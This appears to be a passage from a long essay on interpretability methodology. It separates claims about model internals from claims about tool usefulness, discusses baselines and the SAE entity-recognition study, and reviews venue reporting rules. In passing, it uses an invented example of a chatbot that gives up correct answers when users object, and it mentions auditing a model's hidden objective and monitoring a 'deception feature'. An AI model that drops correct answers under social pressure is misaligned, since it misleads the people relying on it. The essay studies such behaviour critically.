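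Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which DeepMind considers unusually successful at exploratory work, uses tasks mainly at the end. Lindsey finds them useful for validating an insight but not especially helpful for deciding what to try next. Under DeepMind's division of contributions, a non-trivial prediction can serve as the final test of an exploratory finding. The objection about Newton and Darwin is therefore much stronger against a rule that every project must beat a baseline than against separate standards.

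If the researchers claim to have a useful tool, they do need a baseline, and choosing the task afterwards creates a problem. DeepMind allows this choice, but a team that tries enough tasks will probably find one on which its method wins by luck. Suppose a useless method has a 10% chance of beating the baseline on each of ten independent tasks. The chance of at least one win is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The team can deal with this by reporting every task it tried and repeating the successful comparison on new data.

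The blogger Yogesh worries in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that task scores will crowd out understanding even if researchers mean to value both. Researchers who work with a model's internals put in extra effort and then have to compete with simpler methods that don't need it. The projects that survive will be the ones that improved a score, whether or not anyone learned anything. Yogesh wants researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

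This is a plausible account of the incentives, but Yogesh's main example is weaker. Yogesh suggests that natural language autoencoders may fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the explanation may describe thoughts the model never had. Those are serious problems for a descriptive claim, but as a tool, an autoencoder of this kind did help an auditor find a hidden objective. Yogesh also suggests that researchers should choose one goal for a whole project, but they don't have to if readers judge each of its claims separately.

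### What counts as a task

People who agree to judge a tool by a task may still disagree about what the task is. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman wants researchers to specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, the signal (what the decision-maker sees) and a scoring rule. Researchers also need data on how often each signal occurs with each state.

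In Hullman's example, an auditor has to decide whether a model's training data included toxic comments. The auditor sees prompts, the model's answers and descriptions of SAE features. The auditor then either flags the model or doesn't, and scores a point for a correct decision.

Suppose that 40% of the models had toxic training data. Someone who knows only this should never flag a model, and will be right 60% of the time. If an auditor who made the best possible use of the signal would be right 90% of the time, the signal can add up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. A tool that raises a real auditor's accuracy from 70% to 75% has then achieved a quarter of the remaining possible improvement. If the best possible use of the signal gave only 62% accuracy, the task would be a poor test of any tool, because the signal could add at most 2 points.

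What an auditor should do also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an auditor loses 5 points for missing a toxic model and 1 for a false alarm. Without any other information, flagging every model loses 0.6 points on average and flagging none loses 2, so the auditor should flag them all. Auditors told only to be accurate would look careless under this rule. Hullman says user studies often make the mistake of giving people one scoring rule, or none, and analysing the results with another.

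Hullman also argues that changing the explanation method usually doesn't change the best possible score, because an explanation only rearranges information already available. This is true if the auditor already has all the information used to calculate the explanation. But an auditor who sees only a model's answers may learn something new from a tool that reads its activations, such as a suspicion that the model never expresses.

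The framework can measure auditors' beliefs as well as their actions. Researchers could ask auditors how likely each model is to have had toxic training data, which would show whether the auditors missed the information or failed to act on it. But an auditor could reach correct beliefs about the training data by using a false account of how the model works. Decision theory therefore makes claims about a tool's usefulness more precise without testing claims about how the model works.

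### Four combinations

Support for a mechanism and an advantage over a baseline can occur together, separately or not at all.

| | Beats the baseline | Doesn't beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism supported** | Register tokens: image models were storing general information in background patches, and giving them spare tokens improved them. | Causal tracing: restoring certain activations brings back a fact, but this says little about where to edit beyond the choice of layer. |
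| **Mechanism not supported** | Google's misuse probes: they do about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at a tiny fraction of the cost, but nobody has established what their directions represent. | Guided BackProp: its saliency maps stay the same when the network's weights are random, and a simple edge detector produces similar pictures. |

The bottom row includes both untested and failed claims. Google's probes are there because nobody needed to test what they represent, and Guided BackProp is there because it failed a test. If someone worked out what the probes detect, the probes would move to the top row but wouldn't catch any more attacks. A method can also move to the right when someone finds a better baseline, as SHIFT did when Hua tried deleting gendered words.

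## Sorting a mixed paper claim by claim

One paper can contain claims that belong in different cells of that table. The paper that introduced SHIFT made the descriptive claim that certain features carry information about gender, and its ablations still support that claim. It also presented SHIFT as better than the available alternatives, which Hua's word deletion later contradicted. Putting the whole paper in one cell would mean ignoring one of these results.

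Sorting whole papers is quicker, and some decisions, such as an editor's choice to accept or reject, apply to the whole paper. Google DeepMind sorts projects by their main contribution, which suits a team choosing what to work on next. But a paper filed under "understanding" may never have to compare its method with a baseline, and one filed under "methodology" may never have to test its claims about the model. If readers sort the claims instead, each claim gets its own test.

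### Six steps

A reader can sort a mixed paper as follows:

1. List the claims in the title, abstract and conclusion.
2. Ask whether each claim is about the model or about a method.
3. Note the strongest thing its verb could reasonably mean.
4. Find the experiment that supports it.
5. Apply the matching test. A descriptive claim needs causal validation or predictive success, with null controls, and a tool claim needs a task baseline.
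6. Weigh each failure by how prominent the claim is.

Many sentences contain two claims. "Using an SAE, we find that the model represents doubt" makes a claim about the model and also implies that SAEs are useful for finding such representations. To separate the two, it helps to imagine that the team had found the same thing with another method. The claim about doubt would be just as true, but the paper would no longer be evidence that SAEs are useful.

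The verb in a claim implies how much evidence supports it. Joshi and colleagues match common wording to their three causal levels. "Predicts" and "is decodable from" describe only an association, "mediates" describes an effect of intervening, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" can suggest that the researchers have found the one mechanism the model uses.

The last step is there because counting the claims that hold up would favor papers that add minor ones. A paper could make ten small claims that hold up and a large one in its title that doesn't. A claim can also be prominent because other claims depend on it, even if it appears only once.

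### The entity-recognition study

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated why language models sometimes invent facts and sometimes admit they don't know. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if a model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got everything wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

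They then searched SAEs for features that were active on known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse, in all four categories. One feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on "Michael Joordan". When they steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model with the unknown-entity feature, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss without steering.

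The table lists the paper's main claims in plain words.

| Claim | Kind | Experiment in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Some SAE features track whether the model knows an entity | Descriptive | Comparing activations on known and unknown names |
| These features affect whether the model refuses | Descriptive | Steering, with random features as a control |
| Entity recognition is a key part of the mechanism behind hallucination | Descriptive | Steering, and removing a feature's direction from the weights |
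| Another feature predicts wrong answers | Descriptive, or a tool claim if someone offers it as an error detector | Separating right answers from wrong ones |
| SAEs uncover meaningful directions | Tool | The search that found the features |
| The work could help reduce hallucination | Tool | None |

The claim about tracking has held up well. The features responded as expected to 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reproduced the separation between known and unknown entities.

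It is less clear what the features track. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) notes that unknown names have smaller input embeddings, so part of the difference exists before the model's first layer. A null control could keep the trained embeddings and randomise the layers above them, as Méloux and colleagues did for locations. "Knowing an entity" is also a coarse idea. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that for 1,865 of 3,669 entities, Gemma 2 2B got some of the tested facts right and others wrong.

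The steering experiments support the claim that the features affect refusal, at least when the added vectors are large. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as large as the activations. Kumaran and colleagues used a vector only about 3% of the size of an activation to change how often Gemma 3 abstained.

To call entity recognition a key part of the mechanism, the paper needs more than this, because a big enough push may work through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li tested the features at the values they take on ordinary prompts. They paired a question about a known entity with one about an unknown entity, copied the feature's value from the unknown case into the known one, and measured how much of the usual difference in abstention came with it:

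share carried = (abstention after copying − abstention before) / (usual abstention on unknown entities − usual abstention on known ones)

In an invented example, a model abstains on 10% of questions about known entities and 70% of those about unknown ones. If copying the feature's value raises the 10% to 13%, the feature accounts for 3 of the 60 percentage points, or 5% of the difference. In the real experiment, both published features accounted for only a small fraction. The unknown-entity feature increased abstention substantially only when Che and Li pushed it beyond its natural range.

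Another experiment used questions that named the same entity by either its common name or a rare alias. The model was more accurate with the common name, but copying the known-entity feature's value from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt didn't recover the gain. This kind of test can detect effects at natural values, since it did so for a direction that controls refusal of instructions.

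Ferrando and colleagues have some contrary evidence. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. But that edit affects every layer and every token, so it is much broader than switching off one feature on one name. Something along that direction may well matter for refusal even if the feature's activity on the name contributes little.

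To check whether the SAE had found a poor version of a real concept, Che and Li repeated the tests with the difference-in-means direction between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value of this direction into questions about known entities had a strong effect, but removing it from questions about unknown ones had a weak effect. In Gemma, removing it worked better than copying it. The claim that these particular SAE features drive refusal therefore looks weak, but the broader claim that models use some representation of whether they know an entity is still open. The problem is more serious because the paper gives entity recognition a central place in its abstract.

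The abstract's wording also differs between versions. One says the findings suggest "that models might have self-knowledge", while the version on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, says "This shows that models can have self-knowledge". "Suggests" fits the evidence better. The most directly relevant experiments asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity. For unknown entities, steering with the known-entity feature moved its answers only slightly towards "yes", and the model already tended to answer "yes" without steering.

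The feature that predicts wrong answers comes from a different search, in an earlier Gemma model. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which is enough to show an association. Anyone who wanted to use it to catch errors would need to compare it with alternatives such as the probability the model gave to its answer. The paper's main text doesn't make such a comparison.

### What its supervisors valued

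Google DeepMind's team, which supervised the project, later judged that it mattered more as evidence that SAEs can discover things than for what it revealed about hallucination. The team says the researchers found the features by chance while using SAEs to study hallucination. The search didn't involve refusals, so steering with the features could have left refusals unchanged.

This changes the main contribution from a descriptive claim to a tool claim, which needs a comparison with other methods. In its main text, the paper compares the features only with random features and random vectors. Tamoyan and colleagues compared SAE features with ordinary probes on the related question of whether a model will recall a particular fact. The two methods gave similar results across the layers, and the team used probes for the rest of its work because they were easier to apply to many models.

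One argument for SAEs is that they might suggest the right label, whereas a probe works only after somebody has thought of it. Google DeepMind has this advantage in mind. But the search described in the paper started from names already labelled as known or unknown, and those labels would have been enough to train a probe. So the evidence for unexpected discovery is the story of how the project began. It shows that an SAE can lead people to a good question, but from one success we can't tell how often this happens or whether another method would have led them there sooner.

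Che and Li's audit weakens this claim about the tool less than it weakens the claim about mechanism. The features do separate known names from unknown ones, so the SAE gave the researchers a real lead, even if the model relies on the features less than the steering results suggested.

### A survey of wording

Joshi and colleagues checked how often claims in interpretability papers are worded more strongly than the methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the causal level each method could establish with the level the wording implied. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording that could be read as stronger than the method supports. In 76 of these the gap was one level, typically because researchers had patched some activations and then wrote about "the circuit". In the other 23 it was two levels, as when researchers train a probe and write that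 the model "encodes" something.

The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space probably isn't the cause. It varied more by type of paper. The average was 0.64 for 16 papers that looked for circuits and 0.35 for seven applied papers. Applied papers tend to describe how well a system works and have less reason to say what a model "encodes". One of the survey's examples of well-matched wording is the paper on Gemini's misuse probes.

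The survey measured only causal strength, so a paper that made modest claims about its detector's accuracy and never ran a baseline could have scored perfectly. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that applied papers support their tool claims better.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original judgments with some human oversight. When seven models later scored the same claims from fixed instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 at 42%. Agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance.

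Joshi and colleagues give a range of 47% to 54%. They got the lower figure by excusing 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrases, such as "the circuit" for a circuit the team found. This range is much narrower than the spread between the models, so "between a third and two-thirds" is a safer summary.

Some of the rules are also debatable. The survey treats "may encode" as "encodes", which it puts at the highest causal level. But Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, so the survey could mark down an author who followed the checklist.

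All seven models also received the same list of claims, so we can't infer from their agreement whether two readers would pick the same claims out of a paper. Picking out the claims is the first of the six steps and probably depends most on judgment.

Joshi and colleagues warn against using the survey as evidence that the findings are wrong. One of the papers they used to calibrate their judgments included a claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. That claim was stronger than the paper's methods strictly allowed, but several groups had replicated its results. A gap between a claim and its supporting methods is a reason to look at the experiment or choose a weaker verb for the claim.

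### What explainability papers contribute

A second survey covers the wider field of explainable AI. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Semenova and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three leading conferences. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, was the main subject of only 19% of the papers.

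| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Demonstrate a concrete use, such as debugging | 76% |
| Compare itself with existing interpretability or explainability methods | 74% |
| Test whether its explanations are faithful to the model | 56% |
| Run a study with human users | 11% |

Tool claims are clearly common. Mixed papers must be common too. If 56% of papers claim to test faithfulness, which is a descriptive matter, and 76% claim to demonstrate a use, then at least 32% claim both:

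0.56 + 0.76 − 1 = 0.32

The 74% figure covers only comparisons with other explanation methods, which may not include the best alternative of any kind.

These figures describe what papers claim, and the team did not ask Gemini to judge whether the claims were correct. The team checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With such a small sample, the true agreement rate could be between about 70% and 96%.

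The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three-quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately, but 44% said they hadn't known how to check the quality of the explanations. Users' enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that a tool is useful, especially since people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to answer.

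Moshkovitz and colleagues say they are criticizing methods claimed to be useful to people, not research whose primary goal is to understand models. Exempting descriptive claims from user studies makes sense. But "primary goal" describes a whole paper, and a paper written mainly to understand a model can still include a claim that its method helps auditors, which should be tested as it would be in any other paper.

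### Claims that are hard to sort

A paper that proposes a method for discovering circuits or features makes a tool claim, but each circuit or feature the method finds is a descriptive claim that someone has to test before comparing the method with others. Suppose method A proposes 40 circuits and 10 survive causal validation, while method B proposes 12 and 9 survive. If each circuit takes a day to test, A takes four days of testing per surviving circuit and B takes about 1.3. A paper on method A could truthfully say that A finds more circuits, although most researchers would be better off with B. Discovery methods also need a null control, since Drori's search found a neat circuit for a rule the model had never learned.

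Benchmark results are claims about other people's methods. AxBench reports that prompting steers a model better than SAE features do. This is a tool claim, and the benchmark provides the comparison. Using a benchmark also assumes that its score measures something people care about, which needs separate evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest treating a property such as stability as a hypothesis, and checking whether explanations that score well on it help people with a specific task.

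A benchmark can also depend on a descriptive claim. For example, a benchmark that scores auditors on whether they find a hidden rule relies on the model following the rule that the benchmark's makers planted. The makers can check this by testing the model's behaviour on new cases.

The same steering experiment can be used to support several claims, and the evidence needed depends on the claim. "Steering with this feature makes the model refuse" describes an effect, and a comparison with random features is a reasonable control. "Steering with this feature reduces made-up answers" is a claim that the tool is useful, so it needs a comparison with prompting or fine-tuning. "The model uses this feature to decide whether to refuse" is about the model's ordinary computation, so it needs evidence that the feature affects refusal at the values it normally takes.

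Some features pass that last test, although it is demanding. Che and Li applied it to 147 features that earlier researchers had linked to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Copying the features' natural values between singular and plural sentences, using nouns the earlier work had not used, reproduced much of the model's preference for "is" or "are".

The result depended on how Che and Li wrote the new values into the model. They either added each feature's direction in the required amount or searched for a change that brought the SAE's feature values closer to the requested ones. Both methods got the preferred verb right for almost every pair of sentences, but adding the directions reproduced much more of the preference. Che and Li therefore want a claim about use to specify the intervention, including which tokens the researchers edited and how.

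Some papers mention a use only to explain why the research matters. In a personal account, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that papers in the field often mentioned "high-stakes critical applications" or users' trust, but few demonstrated any such use. Srinivas ran a workshop on applications in 2023, and it received surprisingly few papers on the topic.

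A sentence about a method's usefulness is a tool claim if it says the method works now. "Our method reduces hallucination" is one, and it fails the standard for tool claims if the paper reports no baseline. "Our findings may help reduce hallucination" is a hope, so a reader can record that no experiment supports it and give the paper no credit for it. But if the abstract has three sentences on hallucination in hospitals and one on the result, most readers will remember the possible use, and it should count as prominent even though it is hedged.

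Srinivas advises authors to consider removing claims that are hard to prove false. Ferrando and colleagues end by saying that their work "opens avenues for improving model reliability and mitigating hallucinations". It is hard to imagine a result that would refute this, and the paper would lose nothing if they cut it.

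## How descriptive wording protects weak tool claims, and what could prevent it

Authors have little reason to cut a sentence that promises a use. Orgad and colleagues point out that an interpretability paper can get published for a new method alone, without evidence that anyone benefits from it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Promising a use makes the paper look more important without the time and risk of failure that a real test involves.

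Descriptive wording makes a paper's claim that its tool is useful less likely to be challenged. A paper about how a network works doesn't normally need a task baseline, and readers may not expect one for the paper's other claims either.

### Ways to avoid a baseline

The simplest way to protect a weak tool claim is to promise a use in the introduction, such as fewer errors in hospitals, and never return to it. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas. Most of the citations don't credit the papers with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models. Companies may use findings without citing them, but the study gives no reason to assume that a promised use will follow.

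A team can also change what its paper is about after a disappointing result. Suppose it builds a steering vector to make a model more honest, finds that a one-line instruction works better, and retitles the paper "How language models represent honesty". Retitling is fine if the team reports the loss and then tests the new claim properly. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, reported that prompting beat their feature steering, and recommended steering mainly for research. Retitling is misleading if the team omits the instruction's score and uses the steering result as its main evidence for the representation. The team chose the vector for its effect on honesty, so that effect is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

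A weak tool claim is harder to spot when the paper compares its method only with others of the same kind, because the paper does contain a comparison. Orgad and colleagues call this "grading on a curve". They would ask whether steering with SAE features improves refusals more than a targeted prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. Such a comparison, like CircuitLasso's with SHIFT, is still useful to people who have already decided to use that kind of method.

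Finally, authors can use a phrase so vague that readers imagine the benefit themselves. For example, almost any finding "could inform safety research", so no result would prove that claim wrong.

Orgad and colleagues also report a figure from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. This is notable because the authors had chosen to submit to a workshop on that very subject. But one reviewer was enough to put a paper in the count. If every paper had three reviewers who judged independently, the figure would require the complaint to appear in only about 8% of reviews:

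1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.22

Some reviewers may have had the same concern without writing it down. The figure shows that reviewers noticed the problem in a sizeable minority of papers, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in the field.

### A working tool as proof of a mechanism

The opposite mistake is to treat a tool's success as proof of how a network works. For example, if steering with an SAE feature works, researchers might conclude that the feature is one of the model's basic units.

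In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) found a gap between predictive success and explanation in biology. They trained three kinds of network to predict where certain proteins attach to DNA, and used five interpretability methods to score how much each DNA letter mattered to the prediction. They then checked whether the high-scoring stretch overlapped with the site where experiments show the protein attaches.

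The networks learned to predict binding for all five proteins in the study. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site, the typical overlap in one of the networks was more than half with every method. For SP1 and TBP, it was close to zero for most sequences with every method. These two proteins bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, so the network may have used the overall mix instead of the binding site. Or it may have used the site, and all five methods missed it. In either case, a biologist who trusted the explanations because the predictions were good would have looked in the wrong place.

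Zhou and colleagues also found that successful examples were easy to pick out even on the hard tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, reports that researchers often present carefully selected examples, or abilities on which their method works well, and counts this among the field's problems. A few good examples can make a weak tool look useful, and they can also make a doubtful mechanism look real.

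### An abstract, before and after

Take an invented study of a chatbot that gives up correct answers when users object. The team had 400 conversations in which the model answered a general-knowledge question correctly and the user disagreed without giving a reason. The abstract reads:

1. Chatbots that abandon correct answers under pressure could endanger patients.
2. We identify the feature that makes a language model give in.
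3. Steering against this feature reduces giving in by 40%, outperforming existing steering methods.
4. Our results explain a dangerous behaviour and could inform the design of safer medical assistants.

The table compares each sentence with the experiments.

| Sentence | What readers will probably infer | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The study is about medical chatbots. | All the questions were general knowledge. |
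| 2 | The model normally relies on this feature to decide whether to give in. | The feature is more active before the model gives in. Subtracting it at five times its usual strength changes the behaviour. |
| 3 | Steering is the best available remedy. | The rate fell from 50% to 30%, against 38% with the best other steering vector. An instruction to keep correct answers, reported only in an appendix, reduced it to 22%. |
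| 4 | Medical assistants built on this work would be safer. | The team tested no medical assistant. |

The team could defend much of this wording. The fall from 50% to 30% is a 40% reduction, the vector did beat the other vectors, and it is hard to dispute a claim about what the results "could" inform. Only "the feature that makes" and "explain" clearly go beyond the evidence, and both are descriptive. The tool claim in the third sentence is accurate but omits the most important comparison.

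An abstract that claims only what the team tested might read:

1. When users objected without giving a reason, the model abandoned a correct answer in 50% of 400 general-knowledge conversations.
2. One SAE feature tended to be more active before the model gave in (AUROC 0.81).
3. Subtracting this feature at five times its usual strength reduced the rate to 30%, compared with 38% for the best other steering vector and 22% for a one-sentence instruction.
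4. We did not test whether the model relies on the feature at its usual strength, or whether these remedies work in medical conversations.

This version is less exciting but more useful, because a developer would learn to try the instruction first and another researcher would know which experiment to run next. If the team wants to claim that the model uses the feature, the team can copy the feature's natural values between conversations, as Che and Li did with the features for known and unknown names. To recommend steering, the team has to find a setting where the instruction does worse, perhaps very long conversations, and repeat the comparison there on new data.

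### An audit of unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu want to stop authors from treating a good score as proof of a cause. Even when a circuit has high faithfulness, for example, a causal claim about it still depends on the assumption that no other pathway does the same job. Lin and Liu use the term "validation metric substitution" for reporting the score without stating the assumption.

To see how often papers substitute a metric for their identification assumptions, Lin and Liu had two people independently code 30 interpretability papers. Neither coder recorded a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. The coders sometimes disagreed about whether a paper made the substitution. Lin and Liu counted 19 papers that did when they settled disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they settled them against the papers. Even on the lenient count, all six papers on SAEs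 and all three on causal abstraction made the substitution, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on misleading patches has made researchers in that area more careful.

The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. This is a serious weakness, because an abstract can't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The better evidence is a smaller audit in which one coder also searched the main text of ten papers. None had a dedicated section, although six discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and don't present them as representative. Even if they had chosen the papers at random, finding no such section in ten wouldn't rule out that one paper in four has one, since that result would still occur about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

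The audit also seems too harsh on at least one paper, the 2022 study of the indirect-object circuit by Wang and colleagues. Lin and Liu record no test that could have refuted the study's claims. But its completeness tests covered one of the assumptions on Lin and Liu's list, that the circuit includes every pathway, even though the paper has no heading for it. The audit is therefore better evidence that researchers rarely list their assumptions than that they rarely test them.

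### The disclosure protocol and its gap

Lin and Liu propose that authors should:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy for identifying the cause, if the abstract makes a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
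5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

They take the idea from econometrics, where authors who claim that a policy caused something are expected to state the assumptions needed for their data to show it. Economists still disagree about causes, but they can debate those assumptions directly. The fourth requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because authors are allowed to describe a test without running it.

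Lin and Liu's reply to people who see interpretability as engineering leaves a larger gap. They say that the protocol applies only to papers with causal vocabulary, and that other papers can avoid it "by framing claims descriptively", meaning in wording that does not assert a cause. The protocol would still cover "the model uses this feature to refuse", but not "this feature is associated with refusal".

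Weakening the verb is often right, but it doesn't help if the rest of the paper depends on the stronger one. Suppose researchers write that a feature is associated with deception, then call it "the deception feature" and suggest that companies could monitor it. They don't have to list any assumptions, because they have made no explicit causal claim. They also haven't explicitly claimed that a monitor works, and the protocol wouldn't require baselines even if they had. Neither test applies to the paper, yet readers come away believing that the feature causes deception and that monitoring the feature would detect it.

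Lin and Liu could close part of this gap by making the protocol depend on what researchers conclude or recommend, rather than on the verbs they use. A recommendation to monitor the feature would then require a comparison with other monitors. Researchers could still avoid the comparison by dropping the recommendation, but then they would no longer be relying on an untested benefit.

### What genomics researchers propose

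In a much larger review, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers, published between 2010 and 2025, that apply interpretability methods to genomics and related biology. One of the researchers checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with the model's output 98% of the time.

Of the papers reviewed, 86% used a single interpretability method. Nearly half judged the explanations by looking at them, and fewer than 3% tested them in a laboratory. Most reported one to three successes and didn't say whether other cases had failed. Relying on one method matters because different methods can give different explanations. In the DNA experiments, no two methods had an average rank correlation above 0.373 (1 would mean that they ranked the letters of the DNA identically).

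Zhou and colleagues compare the reporting they want with clinical trials, where researchers have to report harmful effects as well as benefits. Because research groups have different resources, they divide their guidelines into three tiers:

- The low-effort tier is meant to be compulsory. Authors use at least three different kinds of method, compare them with random scores, choose their measures before they look at the explanations, and report results for all the test cases. If they show examples, they say how they picked them.
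- The moderate tier adds computer experiments, such as masking the letters that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes more than it does with random masking.
- The high-effort tier adds laboratory experiments. Authors choose the cases by random sampling across high and low scores, register them in advance and report every failure.

They advise researchers to stop after the first tier if the methods strongly disagree or do no better than chance.

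The reporting rules would transfer well to language models, because a team that reports all its cases can't show only three good ones. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, since all five methods failed on SP1 and TBP. The tiers also match the evidence to how much work a team can do, when it should depend on what the paper claims. A small team that says its tool helps doctors still has to compare the tool with what doctors already use. A tool claim could also pass all three tiers without a task baseline, which is a comparison with a method from outside interpretability that does the same job.

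### What venues require now

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) already judges papers by whether their evidence supports their claims. According to its *Acceptance Criteria*, this is the most important question, and authors whose evidence falls short can run more experiments or reduce their claims. *Guidelines for reviewers* requires reviewers to answer the question yes or no and explain why. Reviewers are not allowed to reject a paper because its method fails to set a new record, so a team whose steering vector performs worse than a prompt can still publish if it reports this and other researchers could learn from the result.

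This policy removes much of the pressure to disguise a loss. However, a team can still weaken its claim from "our tool improves monitoring" to "our tool could inform monitoring", and readers may infer the benefit anyway. The policy works best if reviewers treat prominent suggestions that a tool is useful as claims.

For main-track papers, NeurIPS (2026) now has authors choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. The review form is the same for every type, but reviewers interpret the criteria differently for each, and nobody can change the type after submission. There is no type for interpretability or analysis, so most mixed papers will probably be General.

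NeurIPS has its strictest rules for tool claims in the Use-Inspired category. Under its reviewing guidelines, the need for a new method must come from users outside the NeurIPS research community, and authors should compare it with the usual approaches, including ones that don't involve machine learning. General papers don't face these specific demands. Their reviewers consider whether a paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work, but also whether it advances understanding, so a tool that does worse on the task could still count as significant.

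Most findings that a tool loses to a baseline fit poorly in the Negative Results category, because a result there has to be surprising and change how people approach an important question. After AxBench, another steering method that loses to prompting might not surprise anyone.

NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* comes closer to what is needed. It calls for the claims in the abstract and introduction to match the results, and it allows aspirational goals as motivation only if the paper makes clear that it doesn't achieve them. If reviewers enforced this, the invented abstract would have to state that no medical assistant was tested.

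ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several language technology conferences, lets authors select more than one of 11 contribution types. A mixed paper can therefore be both "Model analysis & interpretability" and "NLP engineering experiment" (NLP is natural language processing). This suits mixed papers better than a single choice, but the call for papers doesn't set a separate test for each type. The types come from an earlier attempt to protect unusual papers. When ACL adapted them for its 2023 conference, it hoped to stop reviewers from making unreasonable demands, such as asking for experimental results in a position paper. Applying the right test to each claim would mean adding demands as well as removing them.

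That earlier attempt was at COLING 2018, a computational linguistics conference that gave each of six paper types its own review form. *Towards better interdisciplinary science* (Derczynski and Bender, 2021), written by the conference's chairs, describes the results. Authors chose the type themselves, and 91% of those who answered a survey liked the idea. But the chairs thought plenty of papers were in the wrong category. A frequent error was submitting what looked like an engineering experiment as a linguistic analysis, which is the same error as presenting a tool as a contribution to understanding.

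Derczynski and Bender suggest that some authors didn't know what linguists mean by an analysis. The error doesn't appear to have helped them, since reviewers accepted 33% of the analysis papers and 38% of the engineering ones. The chairs left the papers where they were because they couldn't think of a fair and consistent way to move them. NeurIPS also doesn't let authors change a paper's type, so a wrong choice stands whether it was accidental or deliberate.

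### Comparing the remedies

The table compares five possible rules by what they would cost and how authors could get around them.

| Rule | Cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| List every claim in a table next to its evidence | A little time for authors and reviewers | Leave out benefits that the paper only implies |
| Declare a contribution type | Almost nothing | Choose the type with the easiest test |
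| Label untested uses as conjecture | A few words | Add the label once and mention the use everywhere |
| Report baselines even when they win | Extra experiments and a less impressive result | Put little effort into the baseline |
| Report in tiers, as proposed for genomics | From a few extra analyses to laboratory work | Meet the lowest tier and write conclusions that need the highest |

Only the baseline rule and the tiers produce new evidence, and only the baseline rule produces evidence about whether a tool is worth using. The baseline rule is also the most tempting to game, since a team can spend months on its own method and only minutes on the baseline prompt. Authors could make gaming harder by reporting how many prompts they tried and putting the baseline in the same table as their method, rather than in an appendix. Google's researchers did something similar when they tried eight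 other prompts for the language models they compared with their misuse probes.

A claims table takes little effort to make and works well alongside baselines. In the invented study, the row for medical assistants would have no evidence listed. Authors could leave that row out, so reviewers should start from the title and abstract and add any missing claims. Authors and reviewers won't always agree on what a paper claims, but a dispute over one row is easier to settle than a general complaint that the paper oversells its results.

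Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, would extend this beyond single papers. They propose a public platform that links each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions behind it, and warns readers when one of those assumptions turns out to be false. They cite, among other reasons, a dispute in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism until a third showed that both were partly right. The designers admit that the platform depends on active users, and it has none yet. It would also handle implied benefits less well than explicit claims, because someone has to write a claim down before anyone can trace it.

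Declaring a paper's type is the weakest of the five rules on its own, because the type applies to the whole paper and authors can choose the one whose review questions they would rather answer. The rule is more useful when authors can choose several types and each has its own test. Requiring authors to label conjecture takes the least effort, and NeurIPS already has a version of this rule. But a label in the discussion section doesn't correct three sentences about hospitals in the abstract, so the label has to appear everywhere the paper mentions the conjectured use.

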